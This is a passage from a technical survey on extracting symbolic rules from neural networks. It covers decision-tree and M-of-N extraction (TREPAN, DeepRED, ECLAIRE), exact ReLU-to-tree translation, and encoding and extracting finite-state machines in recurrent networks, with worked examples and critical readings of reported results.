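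TREPAN avoids this problem because the network can label as many new inputs as the tree needs. Craven and Shavlik designed it to work as follows:

1. **Label the training examples** with the network's answers.
2. **Choose a node to expand.** TREPAN picks the node with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there. A node with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 50% scores 0.05, so it comes before one with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 90%, which scores 0.04.
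3. **Draw new inputs.** If fewer than 1,000 examples reach the node, TREPAN makes up the difference with artificial ones. It draws each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data, while respecting the answers already given along the path.
4. **Choose a question.** TREPAN finds the single condition that best separates the classes, then tries to extend it to an M-of-N condition.
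5. **Stop** when nearly all inputs at a node get the same answer, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

In step 4, each extension adds a condition and either keeps M the same or raises it by one. For the three-sensor alarm, the search could go from "smoke" to "1 of {smoke, heat}" and then to "2 of {smoke, heat, gas}". The search keeps an extension only if the split improves, so it can miss a good M-of-N condition whose shorter versions are poor.

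Drawing each feature separately ignores correlations between features. Smoke and heat usually occur together, but TREPAN would also generate many cases of smoke without heat. Drawing features this way can waste questions on inputs that never occur in practice, but it can also reveal mistakes that real data would not, such as the earlier alarm unit's false alarm for smoke alone.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer and limited its trees to 15 internal nodes. They compared it with C4.5, which grew trees from the correct labels without using a network:

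| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, TREPAN | Internal nodes, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

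TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. They also had fewer nodes, though the size limit kept them small. However, each M-of-N question contains several conditions. TREPAN's trees had 21 to 36 conditions each, which made them larger than C4.5's by that measure on three of the four tasks, though only slightly larger on two of those three.

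Because each task has only two possible answers, the table also lets readers calculate what share of the network's mistakes the trees reproduced. The shares are about 90% for heart disease, 83% for votes, 58% for protein-coding DNA and 40% for promoters. MofN's promoter rules reproduced only about 10%, although Towell and Shavlik measured this on training examples. TREPAN aims to match the network's answers and never retrains on the correct ones, which may explain the difference.

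Queries can also explain a single decision. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe methods that generate inputs similar to the original, have the network label them, and fit a small model to the results. The resulting rule may be very accurate near that input and wrong elsewhere. Only three of the 81 methods in their review are local.

### Proving a rule with intervals

TREPAN's fidelity is estimated from a sample of inputs, whereas Thrun's validity interval analysis can prove that a rule holds for every input in a region.

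To prove the rule "if the inputs are in these ranges, the alarm stays off", the method assumes that the inputs are in those ranges and the alarm sounds. It then narrows each unit's range of possible activations, working forwards and backwards through the network. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that it narrows the ranges with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value that linear constraints allow. If a range becomes empty, the assumption was impossible, which proves the rule.

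Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and two hidden units that output x and 1 − x. An alarm sounds if their total exceeds 1.5. The total is always 1, so the alarm never sounds. Working forwards from the input gives each unit a range from 0 to 1, so the total seems to be able to reach 2. Working backwards from the alarm rules it out, because a total above 1.5 would require both units to exceed 0.5, and x would then have to be both above and below 0.5.

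The method can fail on a slightly larger network. Suppose two hidden units output x, two output 1 − x, and the alarm sounds if the total exceeds 2.5. The total is always 2, so the alarm still never sounds. However, the method keeps a separate range for each unit and doesn't record that two units are high only when the other two are low. These ranges allow any one unit to be 0 while the other three add up to 3, so the method can't narrow any range and stops without a proof.

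A missing proof therefore doesn't mean the rule is false. One remedy is to divide the inputs into smaller ranges. If x is between 0 and 0.25, the total is at most 2 × 0.25 + 2 × 1 = 2.5, so the alarm stays off. The same calculation works for the other three quarters. But with ten inputs, dividing each range into quarters gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, cases to check.

Craven and Shavlik pointed out that Thrun's method could verify an M-of-N rule but had no search procedure for finding a concise set of rules. It is more useful for checking rules from other sources than for finding new ones.

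### DeepRED: trees between layers

In 2016, Jan Zilke and colleagues extended CRED, a method for networks with one hidden layer, to deep networks. Their algorithm, DeepRED, starts at the output:

1. Learn a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations of the last hidden layer. One of its rules might be "alarm if h₁ > 0.4 and h₂ ≤ 0.1".
2. For each condition, such as h₁ > 0.4, learn another tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds.
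3. Replace each condition with the rules from its tree, and repeat until the rules refer only to inputs.

DeepRED also prunes the less important parts of the network first, which makes the trees smaller.

The third step can make the number of rules explode. If a rule has two conditions and there are three ways to satisfy each, replacing both gives 3 × 3 = 9 rules. If each replacement also has two conditions, the nine rules have four conditions each, and the next substitution turns each of them into 3⁴ = 81 rules. With three hidden layers, the single original rule becomes 9, then 729, then 4,782,969 rules. Programs remove redundant rules and conditions along the way, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the depth of the network.

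### ECLAIRE: replacing whole rules

The ECLAIRE algorithm, introduced by Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoids this growth. For each hidden layer, it learns a tree that predicts the network's answer from that layer's activations. For each rule in these trees, it then finds which training inputs satisfy all the rule's conditions and learns a second tree that predicts this directly from the inputs. The rules from these second trees vote on the answer.

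ECLAIRE replaces all the conditions of a rule together, so it doesn't multiply the alternatives for one condition by those for another. If each of three hidden layers gives one rule, and each rule has three replacements, ECLAIRE produces nine rules instead of nearly five million. Its running time grows at most in proportion to the number of layers and the cube of the number of training examples. It can process the layers in parallel because it doesn't need the results from one layer to process another.

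The drawback is that the rules no longer show how one layer feeds into the next. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call ECLAIRE decompositional, but its rules go straight from inputs to answers, so it fits the definition of eclectic extraction better.

They compared ECLAIRE with a faster version of DeepRED and with a black-box method that learned one tree from the network's answers. Each entry gives the fidelity, the average number of rules and the running time on a 2016 laptop:

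| Task | Black-box tree | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0%, 1 rule, 0.2 s | 88.1%, 9,150 rules, 391 s | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s | 92.3%, 4,141 rules, 329 s | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3%, 13 rules, 17 s | 89.3%, 599 rules, 523 s | 89.4%, 30 rules, 54 s |
| Telescope signals (MAGIC) | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s | 81.0%, 5,143 rules, 708 s | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s |
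| Neutrino events (MiniBooNE) | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s | 86.4%, 263 rules, 3,983 s | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s |
| Letter recognition | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s | 4.1%, 16,203 rules, 2,849 s | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s |

ECLAIRE matched or beat DeepRED on every task. DeepRED often failed to finish within the six-hour limit, so the researchers had to restrict it to very coarse trees on the larger tasks. They tried several tree sizes for every method and reported the one that did best on the test data, so all the results are somewhat optimistic.

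Using the network's hidden layers helped most on XOR, an artificial task in which the answer depends on whether exactly one of two features exceeds 0.5, and another eight features are irrelevant. Neither relevant feature predicts the answer on its own, so a greedy tree has no good first split. The hidden layers have already combined the two features, which gives ECLAIRE's trees useful values to split on. But its 87 rules are still far more than the four needed to describe the task.

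On the four real tasks with two classes, ECLAIRE had at most two percentage points higher fidelity than the black-box tree and used between two and ten times as many rules. Its rules for tissue type were 88.9% accurate, while always predicting the more common class would be 91.3% accurate. However, they separated the two classes better than the black-box tree did, as measured by the area under the ROC curve.

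On the letters task, the choice of tree-learning program mattered more than access to the hidden layers. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced C5.0 with CART, another standard program, the black-box tree's fidelity rose from 60.3% to 85.2% and ECLAIRE's from 55.7% to 85.3%. The black-box tree had 1,094 rules and ECLAIRE had 3,706. These results suggest trying a black-box tree first, and using the hidden layers only if the tree's fidelity is poor or the layers are of interest.

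### M-of-N rules in convolutional networks

A convolutional network processes an image by applying the same small sets of weights to every patch. Each set produces a feature map, which records how strongly each patch matches those weights. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, asked how well M-of-N rules could describe these networks' individual layers. The network itself computed each layer's inputs, so errors in the rules for earlier layers didn't accumulate.

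Their method first turns activations into true-or-false propositions. For each unit, it chooses the cutoff that gives the most information about the network's output. It then chooses a cutoff for each of the unit's inputs, negates the inputs with negative weights, and sorts them by the size of their weights. For each N, it considers only the N inputs with the largest weights and tries every M. This gives about n² candidate rules for n inputs, instead of exponentially many. The shortcut finds the best M-of-N rule if the inputs can vary independently, but may miss it if they are correlated.

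The chosen rule R has the lowest value of

L(R) = E(R) + βC(R).

E is the share of cases in which the rule disagrees with the unit, and C measures the rule's complexity on a scale from 0 to 1. C is the logarithm of the number of antecedents in the rule when written as plain conjunctions, divided by the largest possible value of that logarithm. The number β sets how heavily complexity counts against a rule.

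One unit in the first layer of a network for classifying pictures of clothes had 25 inputs, one for each pixel in a 5 × 5 patch. Odense and d'Avila Garcez extracted three rules for it. The complexities here are calculated from their formula:

| Rule | Antecedents when written out | Complexity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 13 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 2.5% |
| 3 of 4 | 12 | 0.14 | 4.3% |
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 13% |

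Among these rules, the 5-of-13 rule is best if β is below about 0.05, and the single condition is best if β is above about 0.63. The paper gives the errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but these appear to be fractions rather than percentages, because it also gives an error of "0.013%" for a layer whose rules are 98.7% accurate according to one of its tables.

They then compared the layers of networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each network had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 128 units, and a final layer with one unit per digit. In the networks trained in the usual way, the third layer was the hardest to describe. Many of its inputs were too weak to belong in a rule on their own, but together they had a significant effect. Even the most complex M-of-N rules left considerable errors.

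The first two layers had simpler descriptions when their units used tanh, which levels off at both ends, than when they used ReLU. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that tanh units have fewer inputs that matter only slightly.

The final layer was much easier. This table gives the share of cases in which the rules agree with the final-layer units:

| Dataset | No complexity penalty | β = 0.1 | Average complexity |
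|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti faces | 100% | 99.9% | falls from 0.03 to 0.024 |
| MNIST digits | 99.6% | 98.7% | falls from 0.7 to 0.06 |
| Fashion MNIST | 99.3% | 98.8% | falls from 0.28 to 0.06 |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because if a final-layer unit separates one digit from the other nine, always predicting "no" is already right about 90% of the time. The extracted rules still avoid most of the errors this would leave, often with very few inputs. But those inputs are hidden units, so a reader also needs to know what the units detect. The result also depends on how the network was trained. When the earlier layers came from an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, no M-of-N rule, however complex, described the final layer accurately.

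In another test, Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 digit images to mislead the network. The network misclassified all of them, but the rules for its final layer classified 376 correctly. This is encouraging if the rules are meant to replace the final layer, but it also means they described the network's behavior incorrectly in at least those 376 cases.

### A ReLU network as a decision tree

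A ReLU network can be translated exactly into a decision tree. Each ReLU unit is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its weighted input minus its threshold. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to one linear formula.

Suppose a network has inputs x and y and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x + y − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x − y)

The alarm sounds if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 0.5. The tree first asks whether x + y > 1, which determines whether h₁ is on, and then whether x > y, which determines whether h₂ is on. Each combination leads to its own final question:

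| x + y > 1? | x > y? | h₁ + h₂ | The alarm sounds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | never |
| yes | no | x + y − 1 | x + y > 1.5 |
| no | yes | x − y | x − y > 0.5 |
| yes | yes | 2x − 1 | x > 0.75 |

This tree agrees with the network on every input. Each unit in a later layer adds another question to the tree, with weights that differ between branches because the earlier layers follow a different formula in each. The same method works for convolutional layers with ReLU units, since a convolution is a weighted sum, but not for networks with sigmoid units, because their outputs curve.

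The exact tree is usually far too large to read. The MAGIC network in the ECLAIRE experiments had ten inputs and ReLU layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. A full path through its tree would contain 112 tests before the final one, and each test could involve all ten inputs. The first layer alone can divide the input space into up to 184 billion regions. The dataset has only 19,020 examples, so almost all of these regions would contain no data.

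For a single decision, one needs only the path for that input. The path gives the exact linear formula that the network applies in the surrounding region, but doesn't show how far that region extends in practice or what the network does beyond it.

### Selecting regions and paths

One way to get a shorter description is to keep only the regions that cover many examples. In *Bern2Edge*, Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first train a small network to imitate a larger one. The small network's units use Bernstein polynomials, smooth curves whose shapes are learned during training. The curves' turning points and inflection points, together with a regular grid, divide each first-layer unit's weighted input into intervals. Each interval corresponds to a band of inputs, such as 0.2 ≤ 0.7x − 0.4y ≤ 0.5. The method searches for combinations of up to three bands in which the network gives nearly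 all examples the same answer.

On a standard dataset for predicting whether someone has a high income, this gave 29 to 85 rules, depending on the network and settings. They covered 78% to 96% of the test cases, and a small decision tree handled the rest. The combined system was 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the small network. The rules averaged about two conditions each, but a condition could involve a weighted sum of up to seven features, which is harder to interpret than "age above 40". The rules describe the small network, so their fidelity to the original network must be tested separately.

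In *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, Seidel and Borghoff (2025) build a tree from a network's individual decisions. They run an input through the network and keep the units in the last hidden layer that contribute enough to the output. For each of these units, they keep the input values that contribute enough to its activation. In deeper networks, they repeat this for every hidden layer. They then merge the resulting paths for different inputs into one tree. Their main example is a network that classifies landscapes from temperature, altitude and humidity.

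Such a path can show a user which values mattered in a particular decision. But the word "equivalent" in the title is too strong if the method leaves out contributions that affect the answer. For example, a unit with a threshold of 1 that receives one contribution of 0.8 and five of 0.1 is active because the total is 1.3. The 0.8 alone is below the threshold, so an explanation that discards the five small contributions doesn't account for the activation. Odense and d'Avila Garcez found this kind of combined effect in the third layer of their networks. The merged tree therefore needs a fidelity test on new inputs, like any other approximation.

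### Rules for text and images

Text and images have thousands of input features, many of which mean little individually. For example, *Rule Extraction from Fake News Classifiers* (Iqbal and Howe, 2026) worked with 12,569 features and tested how well a Boolean rule could perform with a reduced set.

*Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) uses image patches as rule antecedents. The method first trains a network to estimate the class of the whole image from one small patch and its position. A second network then receives the image along with these estimates. The extracted rules can refer to both, as in "if this patch looks like part of a 9 and that patch doesn't look like part of an 8, the digit is 9".

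The second network first rounds its inputs to fixed steps, which makes extraction easier. The algorithm builds a rule for each training image by repeatedly adding the condition that most increases fidelity. Each rule must agree with the network on every training image it covers. The algorithm then selects enough rules to cover the whole training set.

| | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 objects | FER2013 smiles |
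|---|---|---|---|
| Network's test accuracy | 99.6% | 92.7% | 92.5% |
| Rules | 1,825 | 22,233 | 7,277 |
| Average antecedents per rule | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Average training images per rule | 473 | 6 | 23 |
| Reported test fidelity | 99.1% | 76.6% | 91.5% |
| Test images that no rule covers | 2.1% | 24.4% | 16.0% |
| Extraction time on 48 processors | 8 hours | 52 hours | 7 hours |

The rules work well for digits, which are centred and similar in size. One rule for the digit 0 covers 3,362 training images and always agrees with the network. Objects in CIFAR-10 vary much more in position, size and angle. The method needs 22,233 rules for the 50,000 training images there, which makes the rules closer to a list of examples than to a general description.

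The reported fidelity is also too high, because Boutay and colleagues count an image that no rule covers as agreement. Without these images, the rules reproduce the network's answer on only about 52% of the test set for CIFAR-10, 75% for FER2013 and 97% for MNIST. The rules also do not explain the patch estimates, because these come from another neural network.

### Compiling extracted rules back into a network

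Alsowail and colleagues fit a CART tree to a trained network's outputs and take their rules from the tree. They then compile the rules into a second network, where each condition becomes a comparison that outputs 0 or 1. Multiplication joins the conditions of a rule, and p + q − pq joins two rules for the same class. With values of 0 and 1, these operations are ordinary "and" and "or", so the second network gives exactly the same results as the rules.

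In places, Alsowail and colleagues describe the whole translation as exact, but they also acknowledge that the tree only approximates the original network. They define a fidelity measure for this approximation but report no value for it. The guarantee therefore covers only the agreement between the rules and the second network. They also call the second network differentiable, but its comparisons are step functions, so gradient descent couldn't adjust their cutoffs.

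The pipeline then looks for rules it can delete. One method removes rules singly, in pairs and in threes, and measures the change in accuracy. On the breast cancer data, removing one particular rule reduced accuracy from 89% to 36%, while removing any of eight others made almost no difference. A second method uses Shapley values, which estimate each rule's average contribution across different combinations of rules:

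| | Original network | All extracted rules | Rules chosen by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94% | 14 rules, 89% | 4 rules, 92% |
| Diabetes | 77% | 31 rules, 72% | 8 rules, 73% |

A method that needs less computation ranks rules mainly by how important their features are in the tree. It did less well on the diabetes data, where it kept 11 rules and accuracy fell to 66%.

The improvement on breast cancer is small and may be partly due to chance. The accuracies in the deletion experiments are all consistent with a set of 171 patients, 30% of the data, so the gain from 89% to 92% is about five patients. The researchers therefore also seem to have measured the effect of deleting rules on the same test patients they used for the final results. Choosing the rules on a separate set of patients would show whether four rules are enough.

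## Translating between recurrent networks and finite-state machines

The networks in the last two sections receive all their inputs at once. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and its hidden units carry information from each step to the next. Rules for a recurrent network therefore have to describe how each new symbol changes the stored information.

A finite-state machine is a set of rules of this kind. It has finitely many states, one of which is the start state, and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. It accepts a string (a finite sequence of symbols) if it ends in an accepting state. This machine accepts the strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s:

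| Current state | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| even (start) | even | odd | yes |
| odd | odd | even | no |

Two states are enough for strings of any length, because the machine only has to remember whether the count so far is even.

### Writing a machine into the weights

Kleene related finite-state machines to nets of threshold neurons. Omlin and Giles (1996) later showed, in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, how to build these machines from sigmoid units, which gradient descent can train.

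Their network has one hidden unit for each state, and ordinary weighted sums can't always update such units. In the example, the "even" unit should come on when exactly one of "the previous state was even" and "the symbol is 1" is true, which a single threshold unit can't compute.

Omlin and Giles instead used a second-order network, in which each weight multiplies the product of a state unit and an input unit. Each product corresponds to one entry in the machine's table. All the weights are H, −H or 0, where H is a positive number called the rule strength:

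- If the machine moves from state j to state i on a symbol, the weight from j to i for that symbol is H.
- If the machine leaves state j on a symbol, the weight from j to itself for that symbol is −H.
- An extra output unit receives H from state j if the next state is accepting and −H if it isn't.
- All other weights are 0, and every threshold is H/2.

With σ for the sigmoid, the two state units in the example change as follows:

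| Symbol | New value of "even" | New value of "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ(H·even − H/2) | σ(H·odd − H/2) |
| 1 | σ(H·odd − H·even − H/2) | σ(H·even − H·odd − H/2) |

A machine with n states and m symbols needs n + 1 recurrent units, m input units and at most 3mn nonzero weights.

### How strong the weights must be

The network starts with "even" at 1 and "odd" at 0, but sigmoid units can't hold these values exactly. Because each output becomes an input at the next step, small errors can build up until the two states are indistinguishable. This table, calculated from Omlin and Giles's rules, shows what happens on two kinds of long string:

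| H | Only 0s | Alternating 1s and 0s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | both units drift towards 0.5 | the active unit falls below 0.5 at the third 1 |
| 5 | the units settle at 0.86 and 0.14 | the active unit falls below 0.5 after about 14 1s |
| 6 | the units settle at 0.93 and 0.07 | the active unit stays at about 0.9 |

With H = 3, the network already rejects "000", which contains no 1s and should be accepted. With H = 5, it can store a state indefinitely but can't keep switching between states.

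Larger machines have another source of error. Several states may lead to the same next state on the same symbol, so that state's unit has several incoming weights of H. At most one of them comes from the active unit, but the others still pass on small values. Let D be the largest number of states that share a next state on one symbol. In the worst case, an inactive unit's value ℓ and an active unit's value g change at each step as follows:

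ℓ → σ(H(Dℓ − ½)), starting from 0

g → σ(H(g − ℓ − ½)), starting from 1

Omlin and Giles proved that inactive units never rise above the limit of the first sequence, and that active units never fall below the limit of the second if ℓ is held at its own limit. The states stay apart on strings of any length if H is large enough to make the first limit low and the second high. The full theorem adds inequalities on how far apart the limits must be, and the output unit needs a further condition because it receives input from every state.

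Solving for the smallest H that gives a low and a high limit yields:

| D | H must exceed about |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 |

These are worst-case figures, and weaker weights often work. Omlin and Giles encoded a random 100-state machine and tested it on 1,000 random strings of length 1,000. Performance improved sharply between H = 5 and H = 6, and there were no errors above H = 6.3. D is typically 4 or 5 in a random machine of this size, which puts the worst-case bound above 9. In *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), Omlin and Giles found that the necessary strength was almost the same for random machines with 10, 100 and 1,000 states, but that it grows with the number of states for some extreme machines.

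If the machine is only a first guess, the network needs other connections that training can use to correct it. Omlin and Giles therefore considered networks whose remaining weights start at random values between −W and W. They derived a limit on W below which the network still matches the machine exactly. The limit rises with H and falls as the network grows. The guarantee applies to the network before training, as with CILP. The proof also does not imply that training from examples would find such weights.

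### Reading a machine out by clustering

To extract a machine from a trained network, one has to decide which hidden states count as the same. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With N units, this gives qᴺ boxes. Their method then works as follows:

1. Start in the box that contains the network's initial state.
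2. Feed in each possible symbol and record which box the network moves to.
3. If the box is new, make it a state of the machine and repeat step 2 from there. If it isn't, record only the transition.
4. When no new boxes appear, merge the machine's redundant states with a standard minimization algorithm.

A state is accepting if the output unit is above 0.5. The method explores each box only from the first hidden state to reach it and assumes that other hidden states in the box behave the same way.

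This assumption can hide the network's errors. For the parity network with H = 3, the method with q = 2 extracts the correct two-state machine, even though the network misclassifies "000". After one 0, the units are at 0.82 and 0.18, in the same box as their initial values of 1 and 0, so the method records a loop and never tests "000".

Giles and colleagues saw a similar effect in trained networks. They generated a random 10-state machine without looking at it, and trained networks with six or ten hidden units on 1,000 labelled strings. Different values of q gave different machines, many with more than 100 states, so they chose the small machine that appeared most often, which turned out to be correct. The networks usually misclassified under 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, while the extracted machine was correct on strings of any length.

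Longer strings expose more of a network's errors. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks with eight state units on each of several training sets from another 10-state machine:

| Training strings | Errors, up to 15 symbols | Errors, 100 symbols | Errors, 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 300 | 9.7% | 26.2% | 25.9% |

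They attribute the increase to the network's internal states becoming unstable on long strings. An extracted machine doesn't have this instability, so it is a better classifier than the network but a less faithful description of it.

### Extracting a machine with queries

The number of boxes also limits the method to small networks. With 50 hidden units and q = 2, there are 2⁵⁰ boxes, about a thousand trillion. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tested the method on networks with 50 or more hidden units in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017). The method couldn't finish a machine in 1,000 seconds, and the unfinished machines often had over 60,000 states.

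Their own method uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a finite-state machine by asking two kinds of question:

- **Membership query:** is this string accepted?
- **Equivalence query:** is this machine correct? If not, the answer must include a counterexample, a string that the machine classifies wrongly.

For the parity task, membership queries show that the empty string is accepted and "1" is rejected, so they must lead to different states. "0" and "11" are accepted like the empty string, and "10" is rejected like "1". L* therefore proposes the two-state machine in an equivalence query.

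Membership queries are easy to answer, because one can run the string through the network. For equivalence queries, Weiss and colleagues build a second machine by dividing the network's hidden states into regions, starting with a single region. They then explore this machine and the proposed one in parallel. If the proposed machine and the network classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample.

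The other kind of conflict occurs when two strings u and v lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed machine. L* never proposes redundant states, so some continuation s makes the proposed machine accept one of us and vs and reject the other. The method runs both strings through the network:

- If the network disagrees with the proposed machine on either string, that string is a counterexample, and L* revises the machine.
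- If the network agrees on both, the region contains hidden states that behave differently, so the method splits the region.

In the parity example, the empty string and "1" both initially fall in the single region. The network and the proposed machine agree in accepting one and rejecting the other, so the method splits the region. The method doesn't need a fine grid chosen in advance, and its splits don't depend on the number of hidden units.

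Weiss and colleagues tested the method on GRUs and LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep from one step to the next. With a limit of 30 seconds per network, it recovered the exact target language for 36 of 54 networks trained on random machines. In one case it stopped too early, with a two-state machine that matched the network poorly. This can happen because agreement between the method's two machines doesn't prove that either matches the network.

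A harder test used strings of letters and balanced parentheses. No finite-state machine can recognize these at every nesting depth, but a larger machine can handle more levels. The researchers trained two networks to 100% accuracy on about 44,600 strings each, then ran L* for up to 400 seconds with counterexamples either from their method or from random strings:

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Greatest depth handled | Agreement with the network on training strings |
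|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | regions | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random strings | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | regions | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random strings | 3 | 94.19% |

One counterexample from the GRU was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. Random testing found no such string.

The method also found errors in an LSTM that recognized simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds it found that the network accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random testing found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The extraction failed, since the last machine had 134 states and was barely better than chance on the training strings. But the counterexamples are real errors in the network even without a good machine, and they may be more useful for finding faults than the clean machine that clustering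 can produce.

### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen argued that a finite-state machine extracted from a recurrent network may be an illusion. Two hidden states count as the same machine state only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input. Hidden states that are close together may not meet this condition, because some networks are chaotic and drive nearby states apart.

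Kolen described a network with three units and no input. A thousand starting points within 0.01 of one another gave different outputs by the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the network's whole range of activity. However finely an extraction method divides the network's states into regions, it will eventually find that one region leads to several others for the same input. Kolen chose the weights, so the example shows that such networks exist but not that training often produces them.

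The second part of the objection is that the observer's choice of regions affects the result. Suppose an observer records at regular intervals whether a rotating point is on the left (l) or the right (r). Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's of nearly the same length. Taken over all speeds, these sequences form a language that no finite-state machine can recognize, because the machine would have to compare runs of unlimited length. With three regions instead of two, the language belongs to a still more complex class, although the motion is the same. However, this example depends on pooling many speeds. At any one speed, the two-region case produces at most three different sequences per turn.

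One reply is to make the network's states discrete. Zeng and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a step function when computing the next state. Das and Mozer built clustering into training, on the assumption that the network's state is a discrete one blurred by noise. Kolen objected to the first approach because direct algorithms for learning finite-state machines already existed, but accepted extraction as an engineering tool, since how the network worked doesn't matter if someone wants only the machine and throws the network away.

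Omlin and Giles's stability proof is a stronger reply for the networks it covers. In these networks, active and inactive units stay apart on every string, so the states belong to the network's behaviour and not just to the regions an observer draws. Similarly, in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, Manolios and Fanelli (1994) observed that networks trained for long enough can become true finite-state machines, because their hidden states are drawn to stable values.

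Query-based extraction also avoids part of the objection. The states of the proposed machine in L* come from differences in the network's outputs for actual strings, and the regions only help to find counterexamples. An observer's choice of regions therefore can't add unnecessary states, but it can still cause the search to stop before it finds a difference that matters.

### How training can produce a machine

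van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed the parity task through training. They trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units on all strings of up to ten symbols, and extracted a machine after each pass through the data.

At first the machine grew into a tree with a separate state for each string, which amounts to memorizing the answers. Then states began to merge. Once enough had merged for every transition to lead to an existing state, the error fell at the same time on strings of all tested lengths, up to 10,000. The final machine still had many redundant states, but minimizing it gave the two-state parity machine.

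Their explanation is that the output changes smoothly with the hidden state. Suppose two strings should give the same answer, but the network is right only about the first. Moving the second string's hidden state towards the first's also moves its output towards the right answer, so gradient descent can reduce the error by merging the two states. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of hidden states merged, and both states in every pair required the same answers for all possible continuations.

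If two strings lead to exactly the same hidden state, the network must treat them identically from then on. This meets Kolen's definition without any choice of regions. Hidden states merge like this only with enough training data and small initial weights, and van Rossem and Saxe found a sharp boundary between networks that memorized the training strings and networks that solved the task at any length. They got similar results on random finite-state machines. In a small transformer trained on modular subtraction, the hidden states didn't merge, though the attention patterns did.

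### Deciding whether a network and a machine are equivalent

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether two deterministic finite-state machines are equivalent. If machines with m and n states differ, they differ on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols.

There is no such general test for networks. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared recurrent language models, which assign a weight to each string, with finite-state machines that do the same. They proved that no algorithm can decide whether the two are equivalent for all ReLU networks with unlimited precision.

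The proof uses an earlier result that such a network can simulate any computer program. It compares a one-state machine that gives a string of n a's the probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ with a network that simulates a program in its hidden units. The network is built to give the same probabilities as the machine if and only if the program never halts. A general test for equivalence would therefore decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible. No algorithm can compute a distance between every such network and machine either, because a distance of zero would mean that they are equivalent.

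The situation is better if the weights the network assigns to strings are known to be probabilities that add up to 1. An algorithm can then decide whether the network and a probabilistic machine differ by more than c on any string. It checks strings one by one until those checked have a total probability of at least 1 − c under both models. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most c under either model, so the two can't differ by more than c on it. This may take a very long time. The problem is NP-hard even for strings up to a given length and networks with very low numerical precision.

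These results concern models that assign weights to strings, while Weiss and colleagues extracted machines from networks that accept or reject strings. Marzouk and de la Higuera list as open whether an algorithm can decide if a finite-state machine accepts exactly the strings to which a network gives at least a certain weight. For ReLU networks, the answer seems to be no, because a result they use themselves shows that no algorithm can decide whether a network gives any string a weight above a given cutoff. That problem is nearly the same as deciding whether the network matches a machine that rejects every string.

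A network on a real computer has limited precision and therefore finitely many states, so exact comparison is possible in principle. But 50 hidden units stored as 32-bit numbers have up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states, far too many to check one by one.

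## Extracting rules from transformers, and compiling rules into them

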